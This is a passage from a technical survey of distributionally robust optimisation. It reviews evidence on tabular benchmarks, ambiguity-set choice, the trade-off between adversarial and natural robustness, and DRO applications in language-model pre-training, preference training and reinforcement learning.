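When a robust method does perform better, its advantage may depend on the degree of shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's lead under one degree of shift can disappear when the same kind of shift becomes slightly stronger. Training on strongly shifted data sometimes protected against all milder shifts, but at other times it did little or even harmed performance under them. A comparison at a single degree of shift is therefore weak evidence for or against a robust method.

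### Tabular data

Tabular data, such as census records and medical files, is well suited to testing DRO because the groups are often known and models can be small enough for the classical theory to apply. In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular datasets. Methods based on decision trees did well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for fairness or robustness. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a study of 15 classification tasks, concluded that improving accuracy on the original distribution is likely to improve accuracy under shift. It suggests combining group DRO with better architectures instead of choosing between them.

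*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates accuracy losses caused by changes in the inputs from those caused by changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, a new region may have more older residents, or people of the same age and education may earn less there. Among 169 pairs of places or periods where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the loss in 87 per cent of cases. When such changes were strong, accuracy on the original data did not reliably predict accuracy on the new data, and the ranking of methods varied from one shift to the next. DRO's results varied greatly with its settings.

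In one of their cases, a tree-based model trained to predict high incomes in California was 81.7 per cent accurate there and 71.4 per cent accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well a person speaks English left accuracy in California almost unchanged and raised it in Puerto Rico to 79.7 per cent. The relation between the original variables and income differed between the two places because an important variable was missing, and DRO could not have supplied it by reweighting the Californian records.

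A divergence set that covers such a change is also very large. Suppose 90 per cent of people with the same recorded characteristics have a high income in the source region and 40 per cent do in the target region. The chi-square divergence between the two distributions is

(0.4 − 0.9)²/0.9 + (0.6 − 0.1)²/0.1 ≈ 2.8.

Any classifier that misclassifies 27 per cent of the source data has a worst-case error rate of 100 per cent over a set of this radius, which is the same drawback that a KL ball has around high-dimensional data. With a smaller radius, the set no longer contains the real shift.

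The August 2025 revision of Liu and colleagues' study is the broadest recent evidence against DRO on tabular data. It covers 45 methods and 172 distribution pairs from eight datasets. Robust methods did no better than standard ones, and model type and tuning method affected the results more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. Liu and colleagues had also found in 2023 that a small validation set from the target distribution helps a great deal. Many users could collect such a set more easily than specify a suitable radius.

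Newer models are still much less accurate on the worst group than on average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares networks pre-trained for tabular data with older methods on five datasets. A small network trained by ERM had a mean accuracy of 72.1 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 44.7 per cent. XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, had 72.9 and 46.0 per cent, and the pre-trained model TabICL had 73.6 and 47.5 per cent. TabICL's worst-group accuracy was less than 3 points above the small network's and about 26 points below its own mean, which leaves plenty of room for a robust method to improve it.

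### How much the choice of set matters

Two recent regression studies are more favourable to DRO. One of them, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), compares five ambiguity sets on predicting house prices in western California from data on the east. The average absolute error was 123,200 for a Wasserstein ball, 126,600 for a KL set, 126,800 for a chi-square set and 129,900 for a set based on the worst share of the losses. The paper's own set, designed for contaminated test data, had an error of 106,900, 13 per cent below the Wasserstein ball's. Cross-validation over geographical blocks determined the settings, so the tuning imitated a shift in location. The comparison shows that the shape of the set can matter considerably, but not how DRO compares with ERM.

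*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) reports improvements in squared error on test data of 36.1 per cent with a KL set and 24.0 per cent with a Wasserstein ball. It also proposes a set whose distributions come from a diffusion model, a type of generative network, and finds that this set does better than both. The paper attributes the weaker results to the KL set excluding inputs outside the range of the training distribution, and to the Wasserstein ball allowing inputs so extreme that the model becomes too conservative. Independent replication would make the result more convincing, since the paper is testing its own method.

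Theory explains how an ill-fitting set can undo the benefits of robustness. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound a model's excess risk under the target distribution instead of its worst case. For losses with slope at most L, the part of the bound due to the shift is

- L times the 1-Wasserstein distance from P to the target, for ERM
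- L times the distance from the *nearest member of the ball* to the target, plus a penalty that grows with the radius, for DRO.

If L = 1 and the target is at a distance of 0.2, a ball of radius 0.1 comes within 0.1 of the target, so the bound improves only if the penalty is below 0.1. Once the radius reaches 0.2, the distance from the ball to the target is zero, and increasing the radius further only adds to the penalty. Both expressions are upper bounds, so a lower value for DRO doesn't prove that it performs better.

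Choosing the radius well requires some knowledge of the shift, and with no information about the shift, reliable learning is generally impossible. Li and colleagues find that DRO has the advantage when the shift's size is known but its direction isn't. If the direction is known and the user greatly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can do better. This method fixes an acceptable loss on the original data and then makes the loss rise as slowly as possible with distance from that data.

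### From adversarial to natural robustness

Adversarial training uses an ambiguity set that contains only small changes to individual inputs, so experiments are needed to tell whether it helps under natural shifts. A photograph of the same kind of object from a new angle usually differs from every training image by far more than 8/255 per pixel, so the bound does not cover it. Adversarial training might still help by teaching a network more reliable features.

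The largest early test, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), evaluated 204 models trained on the ImageNet photographs under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial examples, simulated weather and noise, often carried over little or not at all to natural changes between datasets. The main exception among the techniques examined was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but did not remove most of the loss in accuracy.

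Results are better for changes that resemble small perturbations. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) cites earlier evidence that adversarial training gives some improvement on ImageNet-C, a set of images with artificial noise, blur and similar corruptions. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) cites work from 2020 in which adversarially trained networks were better starting points for new tasks than ordinary ones. This transfer is useful, but it involves further training on the new task, and a model under distribution shift must usually work without such training.

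Adversarial training can also make a model less robust to distribution shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show this for linear regression with core features, which determine the outcome, and spurious features, which accompany it in the training data. A small example shows why. Let the outcome y be standard normal, the core feature equal y, and the spurious feature equal y plus noise of standard deviation 0.5. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature makes no errors on clean data. Under a Euclidean attack with a budget of 0.5, its squared error is 0.5², or 0.25. A model with weights of 0.88 on the core feature and 0.12 on the spurious one has a shorter weight vector, and its squared error under attack is about 0.243, so adversarial training selects it over the first model. If the spurious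 feature later equals −y plus noise, the first model still makes no errors on clean data, but the second model's squared error there rises from 0.004 to 0.061.

When the limit is instead on the largest change to any feature, the relevant length is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 for both models, so spreading the weight brings no advantage. Moayeri and colleagues prove that for this kind of attack the problem arises only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones, since a small weight on them then has a large effect on the prediction.

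*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) finds a trade-off in practice too. Among 55 ImageNet models, natural robustness tended to fall as adversarial robustness rose within the same architecture, and pre-training on more data helped with natural shifts. The effects may differ in size for newer image models, but the mechanism in the linear example doesn't depend on the model's age.

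There is less evidence that methods for handling distribution shift improve adversarial robustness than there is for the reverse. *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) used a diffusion model to generate training images that bridge photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested the resulting classifiers on sketches that an attacker had perturbed. These classifiers were more accurate under attack than classifiers trained with conventional augmentation. Part of this lead may have existed before the attack, because the method was designed to raise accuracy on unfamiliar domains. The paper also used standard gradient attacks, which can overstate robustness.

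### Language models

The objection that reweighting has no effect once a model fits its training data perfectly applies less to pre-training language models. Many continuations of a sentence are plausible, so even a very large model can't predict every next word, and lower loss on one kind of text may mean higher loss on another. Sagawa and colleagues make this point about a 2019 application of group DRO to language modelling.

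DoReMi (2023) uses group DRO to choose the proportions of different sources, such as web pages and books, in the training data. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it runs group DRO on a small proxy model and fixes the mixture before the main model is trained. The main model then minimises the average loss over that mixture. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, the robust solution minimises the average loss over some fixed mixture. This can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of language models. In their counterexample with two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while training on any fixed mixture gives 1.0. A good mixture may still improve the main model, but that would be evidence for better data selection more than for the worst-case guarantee.

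In preference training, a language model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the one they prefer. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes two robust versions. Group robust preference optimisation divides the people or topics into groups and gives more weight to groups with a high loss, with an adjustment so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, and Dr. DPO modifies it to cope with pairs in which the wrong answer is marked as preferred. *BalDRO* (2026) cites Dr. DPO as evidence that DRO makes preference training less sensitive to annotation errors. *BalDRO* itself applies DRO to unlearning, the removal of particular information from a trained model.

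However, protecting against wrong labels is a different aim from protecting against a worst case. Wrongly ordered pairs tend to have a high loss, so a KL adversary would give them more weight, as it does mislabelled samples in classification. An improvement on noisy preferences therefore isn't evidence that the worst-case objective works under distribution shift. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, which is about training one model on its own outputs with guidance from several others, also treats sensitivity to outliers as a known weakness of DRO, and so combines DRO with robust statistics.

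The groups can change during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts problems by how often the model currently solves them and updates the groups as it improves. A second adversary distributes a limited number of attempts among the problems. By step 300, a model with 4 billion parameters was using more than 80 per cent of its attempts on groups that contained less than 20 per cent of the data. This directs computation to where it is most useful for the objective, but the groups describe difficulty during training, and a new subject or style of question could span all of them. *RobustDebias* (2026) instead defines groups by the demographic category a sentence mentions, such as gender or religion. These groups correspond to a shift that a user could specify and test, but they cover only the categories someone has listed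 in advance.
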